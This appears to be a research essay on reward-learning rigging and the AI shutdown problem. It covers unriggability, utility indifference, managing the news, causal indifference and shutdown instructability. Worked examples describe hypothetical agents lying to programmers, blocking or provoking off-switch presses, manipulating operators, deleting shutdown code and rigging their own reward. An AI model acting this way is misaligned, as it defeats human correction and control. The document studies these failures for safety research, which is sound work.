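Asking the father is better by 1 point for both a would-be banker and a would-be doctor. The child still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1, giving up a point on either scale to choose which one applies.

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty relative to another if, for every reward function the process could learn, its best possible outcome is worse than the other policy's worst. They state in Proposition 6 that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it maximises its value.

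The proof sets a threshold for each reward function, between the bad policy's best outcome and the good policy's worst. The good policy's value must exceed the average of these thresholds, weighted by the probability of learning each reward function under that policy. The bad policy's value must fall below the average weighted by its own probabilities. Unriggability makes the two averages equal, so the good policy has the higher value and the agent would not have chosen the bad one.

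By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages. A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice without relabelling. For example, without the 1-point cost, asking the mother is no worse than asking the father under either reward function. But a small change in the payoffs can lead to a sacrifice.

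The robot with levers gives an example of a sacrifice that involves nobody else. It earns 1 for cooking both pizzas if cooking is its task, and loses 0.05 for each turn before it shuts down. If it cooks and shuts down immediately, it scores 0.95 by the cooking standard and −0.05 by the washing standard. Because it has pulled neither lever, its overall score is the average, 0.45. If it cooks and then walks to the lever that makes cooking its task, it scores 0.8 by the cooking standard and −0.2 by the washing standard. Both scores are lower, but the robot still goes to the lever because its overall score is now the full 0.8. Armstrong describes such actions as serving only to "justify" what the agent has already done.

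In a discussion of Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Shah imagines an agent deciding whether to ask a person if they want heroin or administer it without asking. If it administers the drug, it will see the person's ecstasy and learn a reward function that gives 5 for administering and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will learn a reward function that gives −1 for administering and 1 for asking. Asking is better by 2 points under either function, but the agent scores each action by the function it would learn from taking it, so it compares 5 with 1 and administers the heroin.

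Unriggability rules out all of these, but it doesn't help with the chess agent. R_white and R_black always add up to 1, so any result that is better under one is worse under the other. Throwing a game therefore never sacrifices reward under both, and Proposition 6 does not rule it out.

### A fact for every unriggable process

By Theorem 4, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function e(h) after every complete history. The counterpart may require a different set of environments, but that set produces the same observations with the same probabilities. The agent's value depends on the learning process only through e(h), so the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour. This seems at first to close the gap between unriggability and uninfluenceability.

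Armstrong gives an intuitive version in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. A ghost with an opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks and answers in that parent's place. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child hears "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as when two independent parents speak for themselves. The child doesn't control the ghost's opinion, which is the same whichever parent is asked, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

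No ghost is needed if the designer is willing to relabel the rewards. The paper keeps the four worlds of the independent parents and assigns them these reward functions:

| World | Reward function assigned |
|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D |
| BD | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B |

The reward function in each world is the initial average, 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D, plus 1/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D for each parent who would say "banker" and minus the same amount for each who would say "doctor". In world BB, both parents would say "banker", so the result is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D.

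Now suppose that the mother says "banker". Worlds BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is

1/2 (3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + 1/2 (1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B

which is what the child learned originally. The other three answers work out in the same way, because the contribution of the parent whom the child didn't ask averages to zero.

The arithmetic is right, but nobody meant the child to learn these "facts". When both parents recommend banking, the true goal is apparently to be a banker and, to a lesser degree, to avoid doing well as a doctor. The paper notes that assigning 2R_B to world BB, 2R_D to world DD and 0 to the other two works equally well. When the parents disagree, then, the child's true goal could be an even mixture of the two careers, or the child could have no goal at all. These accounts predict the same behaviour, so nothing the child does or sees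 can decide between them.

Sometimes relabelling isn't enough, and the theorem's construction has to add environments. In another of the paper's variants, the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to follow, and then the child sees both notes. The child now knows which of the four worlds it is in, so uncertainty about the other parent can no longer account for the difference. The construction adds twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Their effects cancel, so the child still sees each pair of notes with the right probability.

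The same construction gives an even stranger result in the chess game. The coin actually lands the same way whether or not the agent swaps its rewards, so there are two possible worlds. The enlarged prior spreads its probability equally over four worlds, adding two in which swapping the rewards would change how the coin lands. In both possible worlds, the assigned reward function is 1/2 R_white + 1/2 R_black, which equals 1/2 however the game ends, so only the two impossible worlds affect the agent's choices. The process is uninfluenceable by definition under this prior, but the agent still swaps its rewards and loses on purpose.

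So the value of a proof that a process is uninfluenceable depends on the prior and the rule it assumes. If designers want "uninfluenceable" to have its ordinary meaning, they have to check that the environments in the prior are possible and that somebody in each environment would endorse the reward function assigned to it.

### Learning the wrong fact

Even with an honest prior over possible environments, an agent may not learn the right thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong borrows the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard picked at random and believes the answer, it has a proper learning process. After hearing "cake", it knows that either this guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or this guard is a liar and people prefer death. The answer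 depends on a real fact about the world, but that fact doesn't reveal which one people prefer.

Under the more careful plan, the AI works out which guard is truthful and accepts that guard's answer only once it is sure. This plan is riggable. If the AI has nearly identified the truthful guard, expects to hear "cake" and finds death easier to maximise, it can walk away before it becomes certain. If it is powerful enough, it can take control of the guard and force a different answer.

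Koen Holtman, in a comment on the paper, argues that this mathematical approach is probably a dead end. His best example is a reward function that counts how often the human teacher smiles. If the learning process assigns this function probability 1 after every history, nothing the agent does can change that probability, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman concludes that the property needs further constraints, and suggests models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

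The example is correct. In the value formula, P(R | h) is always 1, so the covariance is zero and the agent can't gain by altering what it learns. It gains by raising R(h), the payoff of a reward function that was badly chosen from the start. Armstrong had already warned in *Reward function learning: the learning process* that a process which never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and that being uninfluenceable doesn't make a process good. Holtman's comment therefore doesn't refute a claim in the paper. It adds a clear case where a person's mind is on the path to reward even though it has no part in choosing the reward function. "Dead end" goes too far, because uninfluenceability with an honest prior prevents an agent from rewriting its goal by influencing its teacher. An agent that can do so is dangerous even when all the candidate goals are good.

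The drug shows that the agent can influence a person without influencing what it learns. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that doesn't depend on such an obviously bad reward function. Bob would normally want an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. Once exposed to them, he always wants to see them, but he returns to his normal state if the system leaves him alone. Suppose the system optimises for whatever Bob wants at the start. What he wanted then is a fact about the past, so learning it is uninfluenceable. If Bob happens to start as a conspiracy theorist, the system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, which prevents the recovery he would have made if left alone. The paper calls this "reward lock-in".

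Judging each step by what Bob wants at the time is no better. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. They find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system may only do nothing.

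An agent can also harm people to learn from them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that uninfluenceable learning gives the agent an incentive to seek more information about its goal. This is usually welcome, but in one of the paper's examples the agent forcefully interrogates its user. The interrogation doesn't change what the user wants, so the definition of uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule it out.

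Holtman also worries that if people or the agent can obviously influence the reward function in the real environment, a prior that rules this out must make some peculiar assumptions, with consequences that may be unsafe or merely wasteful. He says he couldn't illustrate this to his own satisfaction with a toy example. The enlarged prior for the chess game is an example. It makes the process uninfluenceable by giving half of its probability to worlds where the agent's swap controls the coin, and it supports the same manipulation that uninfluenceability was supposed to exclude.

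Armstrong would prefer to look first for constraints on the actual environment, and turn to the agent's prior only as a fallback. This is sensible for a weak system, because an agent can't rig an answer that it can't reach. In *Reward function learning: the value function*, he compares a goal that the agent looks up on a read-only list with one on a list that it can also write to, and notes that the first kind easily becomes the second as the agent grows more powerful. A barrier that relies on the agent's weakness therefore needs rechecking whenever the agent's abilities improve.

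### Whether there is a fact to learn

Uninfluenceable learning requires a fact about people that is settled before the agent acts. In the comments on Armstrong's post about uninfluenceable agents, one participant describes a dispute over whether such a fact exists. Optimists about value learning treat a person's true values as already fixed, as most methods for inferring goals from behaviour do, and see no reason to build anything else. Pessimists reply that people construct their ultimate values through reflection over time, so an agent that looks for those values at the start will learn the wrong thing. Another participant objects that the values must already be implicit in the algorithm that a person's brain runs, because otherwise she would have no reason to care where her reflection leads.

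The first participant eventually distinguishes two kinds of value. Narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, plausibly exist before reflection. Ambitious values, about how the universe should go in the long run, emerge only at the end of it. If that is right, an agent can learn narrow values in an uninfluenceable way. For it to learn ambitious values that way, its designers would first have to choose which process of reflection counts and keep the agent from interfering with it.

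Even where the fact exists, the agent never observes it directly. It sees only what people say and do, and it can't learn from those data alone how they relate to what people want. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the designer must supply that link. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this assumption poorly describes answers that the agent has tampered with. Shah gives an example of a bad link. A robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, and it finds apples easier to grip than bananas. It throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she wants apples.

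Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger property has drawbacks. They write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. To avoid this, designers must define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent", and they can't correct their mistakes later. Armstrong has suggested that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and that ways to measure and control rigging would be worth studying. But a measure that recorded only how far an action shifts the expected reward function would give the chess agent's swap a score of zero.

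## Does balancing the payoffs make an agent leave its off switch alone?

An off switch is the simplest way for people to correct an agent, giving it a single yes-or-no answer about what to do next. The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes changing an agent's goal at the press of a switch as the most basic form of learning values from observation. Conservation of expected ethics and unriggability fix the average of what an agent expects to learn, while utility indifference makes it expect the same value whether or not somebody presses the switch.

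Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code isn't enough if the agent can edit that code. An agent that wants paperclips and understands the routine will predict that running it means fewer paperclips, and will delete it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that penalties for interference have a similar weakness. If the agent still gains by misleading its programmers, it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and would rather build an agent that has no reason to mislead its programmers.

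### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists the people who try to correct it. They study a small version of the problem with three time steps. First the agent takes an action a₁. Then the programmers either press the off switch or don't, and the agent observes whether they pressed it. Finally the agent takes another action, a₂.

The programmers have a normal utility function U_N, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt to state their goals. They also have a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards the agent for shutting down safely. (Writing U_S is hard in its own right, because an agent in the middle of a building project could endanger people by abruptly letting go of its heavy machinery.) The task is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

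1. If somebody presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
4. The agent builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to reward the agent according to U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. This meets the first requirement, but the agent now prefers whichever case has the higher payoff.

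Suppose that normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 5, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. It could instead give up 1 unit of U_N to cut the probability of a press to 0.1, perhaps by lying to the programmers. It would then expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6, so it blocks the button. Raising the value of shutdown removes this motive but eventually gives the agent a motive to get the button pressed, as the table shows for a further action that gives up 1 unit and raises the probability of a press to 0.9.

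| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Pay 1 to make a press unlikely (0.1) | Pay 1 to make a press likely (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

Soares and colleagues prove both effects in general. They show in Theorem 1 that the agent will prefer any given action that lowers the chance of a press, even at some loss of U_N, if the value of shutdown is low enough. They show in Theorem 2 that it will prefer any given action that raises the chance of a press, even at some loss of utility, if that value is high enough. The motive to cause a press may be the more dangerous one, because an agent that can't reach its own button could deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

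In this example the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25, and the agent leaves the button alone between them. If interfering lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. As that reduction approaches zero, the range shrinks toward 10, the balancing value, which is the most that the agent could get from U_N if nobody pressed the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same balance in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. It earns 1 for each electric car. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for the press to come earlier or later. With these rewards, it lobbies for delay. Holtman then varies the reward for an electric car after the press. The agent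 stops lobbying when that reward is 2, the same as for a petrol car before the press, and lobbies for an earlier press when it is 2.5.

A fixed shutdown payoff works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 20 from U_N, a shutdown worth 10 becomes a loss it has reason to prevent. If a setback reduces its prospects to 4, the same shutdown becomes attractive. People can't solve this by setting the payoff when they press the button because, as Holtman notes, the agent would then lobby them over the amount.

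### From a detonator to a compensatory reward

The payoffs can be balanced using the agent's own expectations, an idea that goes back to Armstrong (2010). *Utility indifference* describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it would probably skip that step because the plan is simpler without it, leaving the person able to stop it.

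Let X be the event that sets off the explosives, with X = 1 for detonation and X = 0 for none. For each possible history up to X, let E₁ be the set of worlds that share this history and in which X = 1, and let E₀ be the set in which X = 0. Armstrong leaves the AI's utility u unchanged wherever X = 0 or X never comes up. In a world ω where X = 1, he replaces it with

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U is the average utility of a set of worlds. The correction subtracts what the AI expected from detonation and adds what it expected otherwise, so the two are equally good on average. He proves that the AI's decisions before X then don't depend on the probability of detonation.

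Soares and colleagues adapt a later version of Armstrong's method to the shutdown button. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The final action doesn't affect f, so an agent that observes a press still does whatever U_S ranks highest, and shuts down. Before that, the correction gives both branches the same expected value:

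E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

The agent's calculation no longer includes the probability of a press. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9. Blocking is worse by exactly the utility the agent gives up to do it, however small that is and however much blocking changes the chance of a press.

Armstrong's *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017) reduces the whole family of methods to one payment. Suppose an agent has reward function R₀ and follows policy π₀, and its designers want to change these to R₁ and π₁. The compensatory reward that stops it from resisting or seeking the change is

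V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

where V is the agent's own estimate of what it will receive. An agent that expects 10 now and 5 after the change gets a payment of 5.

The formula also explains why some learning systems need no compensation. A Q-learning agent values each situation as if it will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does. If people interrupt it by overriding its actions, its reward function and estimates stay the same, so the compensation is zero. Arbital contrasts this with Sarsa, an algorithm that learns from the rewards it actually receives and so may learn to avoid situations that lead to interruption. The entry also warns against expecting too much from the Q-learning result, because the algorithm can't represent an interruption and a more general system probably could.

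### Managing the news

With the correction, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain nobody would press the button. That belief is false, and the agent can gain by acting on it.

Suppose conditions are equally likely to turn out good or bad, and U_N is 10 if they are good and 0 if they are bad. If button presses are independent of conditions, the average U_N given no press is 5. Now suppose the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed exactly when conditions are bad, but doing so reduces U_N by 1. If nobody has pressed the button, conditions must be good, so the average U_N given no press is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent therefore prefers to make this arrangement.

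The expectation constraint holds exactly under both options. A press and no press are each worth 5 if the agent leaves the button alone, and each worth 9 under the scheme. The payment makes the two branches equal in value, but the agent decides which conditions lead to a press. Conditions are still bad half the time, and the agent has spent 1 unit to make the absence of a press evidence that conditions are good.

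Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase they take from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticise evidential decision theory for valuing acts as evidence about their outcomes. In their example, a small mechanical arm presses the shutdown button if a coin lands tails. If programmers control the button instead and the agent can't reach it, the agent could commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly for it, so that the programmers shut it down in those cases. If the programmers tend to press the button after something the agent considers good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

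Telling the agent to treat the chance of a press as fixed leads to the same behaviour. Arbital describes an agent that gives a weight of 0.75 to its normal utility given no press and 0.25 to its shutdown utility given a press. This agent would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75 percent chance of winning. If the weights must match the true probabilities, there may be no stable plan. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth and the agent initially assigns a 10 percent chance to a press. Pressing exactly when the asteroid hits seems to lower the chance of a hit to 10 percent. But this plan makes a press 99 percent likely, and with that weight, pressing exactly when the asteroid misses looks better. That makes a press 1 percent likely, so the first plan looks better again.

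Armstrong's original design avoids this problem by using an event X that the agent can't make coincide with bad conditions. He recommended a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant, and one of his proofs assumes that X is independent of everything before it. But people press an off switch when they see something wrong, so a useful switch has to be correlated with conditions.

He had a second reason for recommending a quantum measurement. If the AI works out that X = 0 is impossible, the correction requires dividing zero by zero. The news-managing agent creates this situation in every bad state, because the chance of no press there is zero, so the average given no press is undefined.

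### Repairing the payment with do()

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave the details to later work. An intervention is the natural tool, because under do(no press) the button's state carries no information about conditions. Whether this works depends on how much of the payoff the designer calculates under the intervention.

One option is to leave the agent's payoff unchanged when nobody presses the button and, after a press, to give the agent the average of U_N under do(no press). Under the scheme, this average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. When conditions are good, nobody presses and the agent gets 9. When they are bad, it gets 4 instead of the −1 it would have had without a press. Its expected payoff is 6.5, still more than the 5 it would get by leaving the button alone.

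The other option is to give the agent, after a press, the reward it would have received without one in the same conditions. The scheme then yields 9 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, which averages 4, so the agent leaves the button alone.

| Payment after a press | Leave the button alone | Press exactly when conditions are bad | The scheme pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average U_N given no press | 5 | 9 | 5 |
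| Average U_N under do(no press) | 5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| U_N under do(no press) in the same conditions | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The averaged compensation fails for the same reason that unriggability failed in the chess game. It fixes the average value of a press, but the agent can still choose when to collect it, and gains by making presses more likely when conditions are bad. Matching the compensation to the conditions removes that gain.

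The published repair agrees with the last row. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define causal indifference, which they attribute to Jessica Taylor, as choosing the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

This formula evaluates the entire objective under intervention, including the payoff when nobody really presses. The scheme scores 4 on the first term, while leaving the button alone scores 5. The second term can't make up the difference as long as U_S depends only on whether the agent shuts down properly. The formula also requires less information from the designer than the state-by-state payment seems to. That payment requires a counterfactual for each occasion, but its average over all conditions is E[U_N | do(no press)], which a designer can calculate from a model of interventions alone.

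Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, illustrates this objective with a hidden three-sided die that nearly always does nothing. Very rarely, it either jams the button so that nobody can press it or pushes the button down. The agent gets U_N if the die jams the button, U_S if the die pushes it, and nothing otherwise. In both rare cases, physical force on the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to press it or prevent a press. The agent also has good reason to prepare for both cases, because it will learn which utility function applies only when it sees the button.

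Taylor finds two problems with this. First, the agent accepts bad bets because it plans as if the button's state were unrelated to what the humans intend. Suppose the humans intend a press half the time, and somebody offers the agent a bet that costs 1 if the button does what they intended and pays 3 if it doesn't. The agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, but it actually loses 1 almost every time.

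The second problem is that the agent may again manipulate the humans. In some of the worlds that count towards U_N, the humans tried to press the button and it jammed. They will then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. That would reduce U_N, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. Taylor thinks that telling the humans to accept a jammed button would be brittle and unrealistic.

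Both criticisms are sound, and neither depends on managing the news. Intervening on the button removes the agent's interest in the button, but not its interest in the people around it. A designer could instead intervene earlier, on the human's decision to request shutdown, so that in the imagined case nobody tries to press the button. That helps, but whatever worried the humans is still there, and they may act on it in another way.

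### What a perfectly balanced agent still does

Even if both problems had solutions, indifference would remove only the agent's motive to influence the button. Carey and Everitt say indifference removes the "instrumental control incentive" on the instruction, meaning that the agent gains nothing from its effect on the instruction. The agent may still affect the instruction for another reason, or for no reason.

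Suppose two actions are each worth 10 under U_N, but one leaves a 0.9 chance of a press and the other a 0.1 chance. A balanced agent has no preference between them. If a third action is worth 10.01 and happens to cut the cable to the button, the agent takes it. It does this for the extra 0.01, not to disable the button, and the balanced payoffs mean that it loses no utility when the button stops working.

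In a formal example from Carey and Everitt, the accidental effect falls on a person. A human operator is equally likely to want the AI shut down or left running. She requests what she wants unless the AI manipulates her, in which case she may not request shutdown even when she wants it. Manipulating her also brings the AI some small gain in normal reward. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the AI chooses to manipulate her. It obeys every request it receives, but she sometimes fails to request the shutdown she wants, and her expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

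A similar gap affects the mechanisms that carry out a shutdown. Suppose an agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop when somebody presses the button would lower U_N by 0.01. If they didn't stop, U_S would be 1,000 lower in a shutdown. Under the compensatory formula, the agent leaves the feature out. Its correction f subtracts the expected value of U_S, so when that falls by 1,000, the correction rises by 1,000. Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that no loss under U_S, however large, outweighs any gain under U_N. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code or builds a successor. Arbital concludes that designers should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function.

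This failure follows from the fifth requirement. A pure U_N-maximiser that expects no press wouldn't spend anything on obedient machines, and the balanced agent behaves exactly like one until it sees a press, but under the fourth requirement it should spend something. Soares and colleagues recognise this tension and ask how much time and effort an agent should be willing to give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. An unlimited amount is a poor answer, since the agent might then spend vast resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

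Causal indifference does better here because its formula adds E[U_S | do(press)] instead of subtracting it. The 1,000 therefore counts in full and outweighs the 0.01, so the agent installs the feature. Designers still have to choose how much weight to give U_S relative to U_N. If they give it too little, a large gain in U_N could outweigh obedience.

The agent also protects only what lies downstream of the intervention. If the designer intervenes on the button, the agent protects the wire from the button to its controls, but not the path from the operator's finger to the button. If the designer intervenes on the request, the agent protects that path too. The agent has no reason in either case to keep the operator well informed, because her knowledge affects the outcome only through her request.

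### Asking for more than indifference

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the human's side and define what it would take for her to be in control. They write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 for a completed shutdown that includes any subagents, and U for the human's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
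- It ensures that the human is vigilant. She requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect to be better off with the agent shut down than with it running.
- It is cautious, so that shutting it down has an expected utility of at least 0 for her.

An agent could satisfy any rule about the shutdown requests it actually receives by making sure nobody ever makes one. The do() in the first condition closes this loophole by testing what the agent would do if a request came anyway. Caution closes a different loophole, in which the agent makes itself so indispensable that a sensible person wouldn't dare switch it off.

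Together the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever running the agent would be worse for her than shutting it down, she requests shutdown and the agent complies. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, which would give her an expected utility of at least 0 by the caution condition.

An agent could also benefit the human by working out what she wants and ignoring what she says. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, yet still shuts down whenever she would really want it to. They call such an agent "shutdown aligned". But if she changes her mind and just wants the chatbot to obey her, her expected utility is −1, when an immediate shutdown would have given her 0. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are necessary and sufficient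 for an agent to remain at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

Both kinds of indifference can produce shutdown instructable behaviour (a slightly weaker version of it, for utility indifference), but only if the agent leaves the human vigilant, which it doesn't in the example of the manipulated operator. Indifference therefore has to be combined with something that keeps the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt suggest that debate between AI systems could help with this, and that indifference could still be useful for discouraging lies.

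Their own algorithm maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, and it is sound by construction. But vigilance and caution are both defined by the human's true utility function, so a designer would need that function to apply the algorithm directly. As they point out, a designer who had it could tell the agent to maximise it and would have little need for an off switch.

The definition also permits some manipulation. A shutdown instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant user would still prefer to keep it running. It could also manipulate the user into being vigilant.

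### Is the problem solved?

Holtman answers Soares and colleagues by designing a safety layer that converts the utility function of any utility-maximising agent into a corrigible one. He proves that the resulting agent meets all five of their requirements and a sixth of his own. Like Armstrong, he has the agent compute the balancing term when someone presses the off switch. The agent also has a reason to protect the main parts of its safety layer, which Soares and colleagues couldn't achieve.

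The proofs cover a large class of what Holtman calls non-hostile universes. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer, and how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack is an open problem. Holtman also mentions his later paper, in which an agent provably satisfies every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would ideally want. His result shows that the five requirements are compatible, but they concern what the agent has reason to do, so meeting them doesn't rule out the cut cable or the manipulated operator.

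*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces material from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the supplement, MIRI held workshops on the switch problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good idea. One clever fix amounts to making the agent believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an agent has a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, so that setbacks coincide with an event it considers impossible.

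A commenter replied that utility indifference, with a known adjustment to stop the AI from managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching an AI's goals without giving it a reason to control the switch. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives an extra £10. This payment is based on his position and the traffic at the time of the press, so Bob gains nothing by arranging for a press when the traffic is bad.

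The commenter is right about the narrow problem, but Bob also won't spend one extra minute on a route that passes close to both places, because the payment covers any delay. The supplement requires an AI that keeps the switching code even when it could delete it, and that installs the same button in every robot it builds. An agent with Bob's payoffs would do neither if that lowered its payoff at all. So the disagreement is largely about what counts as the problem. The commenter's solution meets the second and third requirements, and MIRI also wants the fourth.

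Other replies questioned how much MIRI's failure proves. One pointed out that *Corrigibility* considers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that the arguments for restricting attention to them are weak. That restriction matters. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even to their own detriment. So the difficulty doesn't come only from a clumsy choice of U_N and U_S.

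*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* traces the difficulty to the structure of the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent prefers outcome A₁ to A₂, both occur only if nobody presses the button, and B is what happens after a press. The designers want an agent that won't act to get A₁ instead of B, or B instead of A₁, and likewise for A₂ and B. The agent can't value B equally with both A₁ and A₂, because it would then have to value A₁ and A₂ equally. Its preferences must therefore have a gap, with no ranking between B and the other two, but a standard expected utility maximiser ranks every pair of outcomes. Compensatory rewards avoid the need for a gap by making the value of B depend on what the agent has given up, so that B is worth more when it replaces A₁ than when it replaces A₂.

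Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, accepts the gap and does not try to balance the payoffs. A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's operation, and shutdown makes it shorter. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. He proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, so it gains nothing by making its own shutdown more or less likely. He also argues that such an agent can still be useful.

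Whether such an agent leaves its off switch alone can depend on how it evaluates each trajectory length. Suppose a long trajectory is worth 10 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones, while a short one is worth 2 in either. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the agent gives both lengths equal weight. As before, it can give up 1 to arrange to be shut down exactly when conditions are bad. If it conditions on each length, arranging the shutdown scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 and doing nothing scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, so the agent arranges the shutdown. If it instead evaluates each length under an intervention that sets the length from outside, arranging the shutdown scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and doing nothing still scores 3.5, so the agent leaves its off switch alone.

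## Does it help to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent?

An agent that plans under an intervention on its off switch no longer gains from the timing of its shutdown. Designers can do something similar with a goal that the agent is still learning. They define the goal by an event in an imagined world instead of an event the agent can bring about, so the agent can only try to work out what happens in that world.

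Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope that contains a new agent's reward function. If the agent must maximise the reward function that somebody put there an hour ago, it can't change that function, but the function won't reflect anything people have realised since. If it must maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, the goal is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own reward function and put that inside. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour's time had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what people would otherwise have written.

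### Building a goal from a default policy

The last instruction generalises to any learning process, however easy to rig. The designer picks a default policy π₀, a fixed reference behaviour that the agent never has to carry out. It might be to do nothing, or only to ask people questions. In each possible environment μ, the default policy would lead to certain histories, and after each of these the original process would give every reward function R some probability. Averaging over the histories gives

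P(R | π₀, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

After a real history h, the agent's new probability for R is the average of these values over environments, weighted by its credence in each:

P_new(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | π₀, μ) P(μ | h)

This definition has the form of an uninfluenceable process, because the agent's actual actions affect it only through P(μ | h), the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in given its history h.

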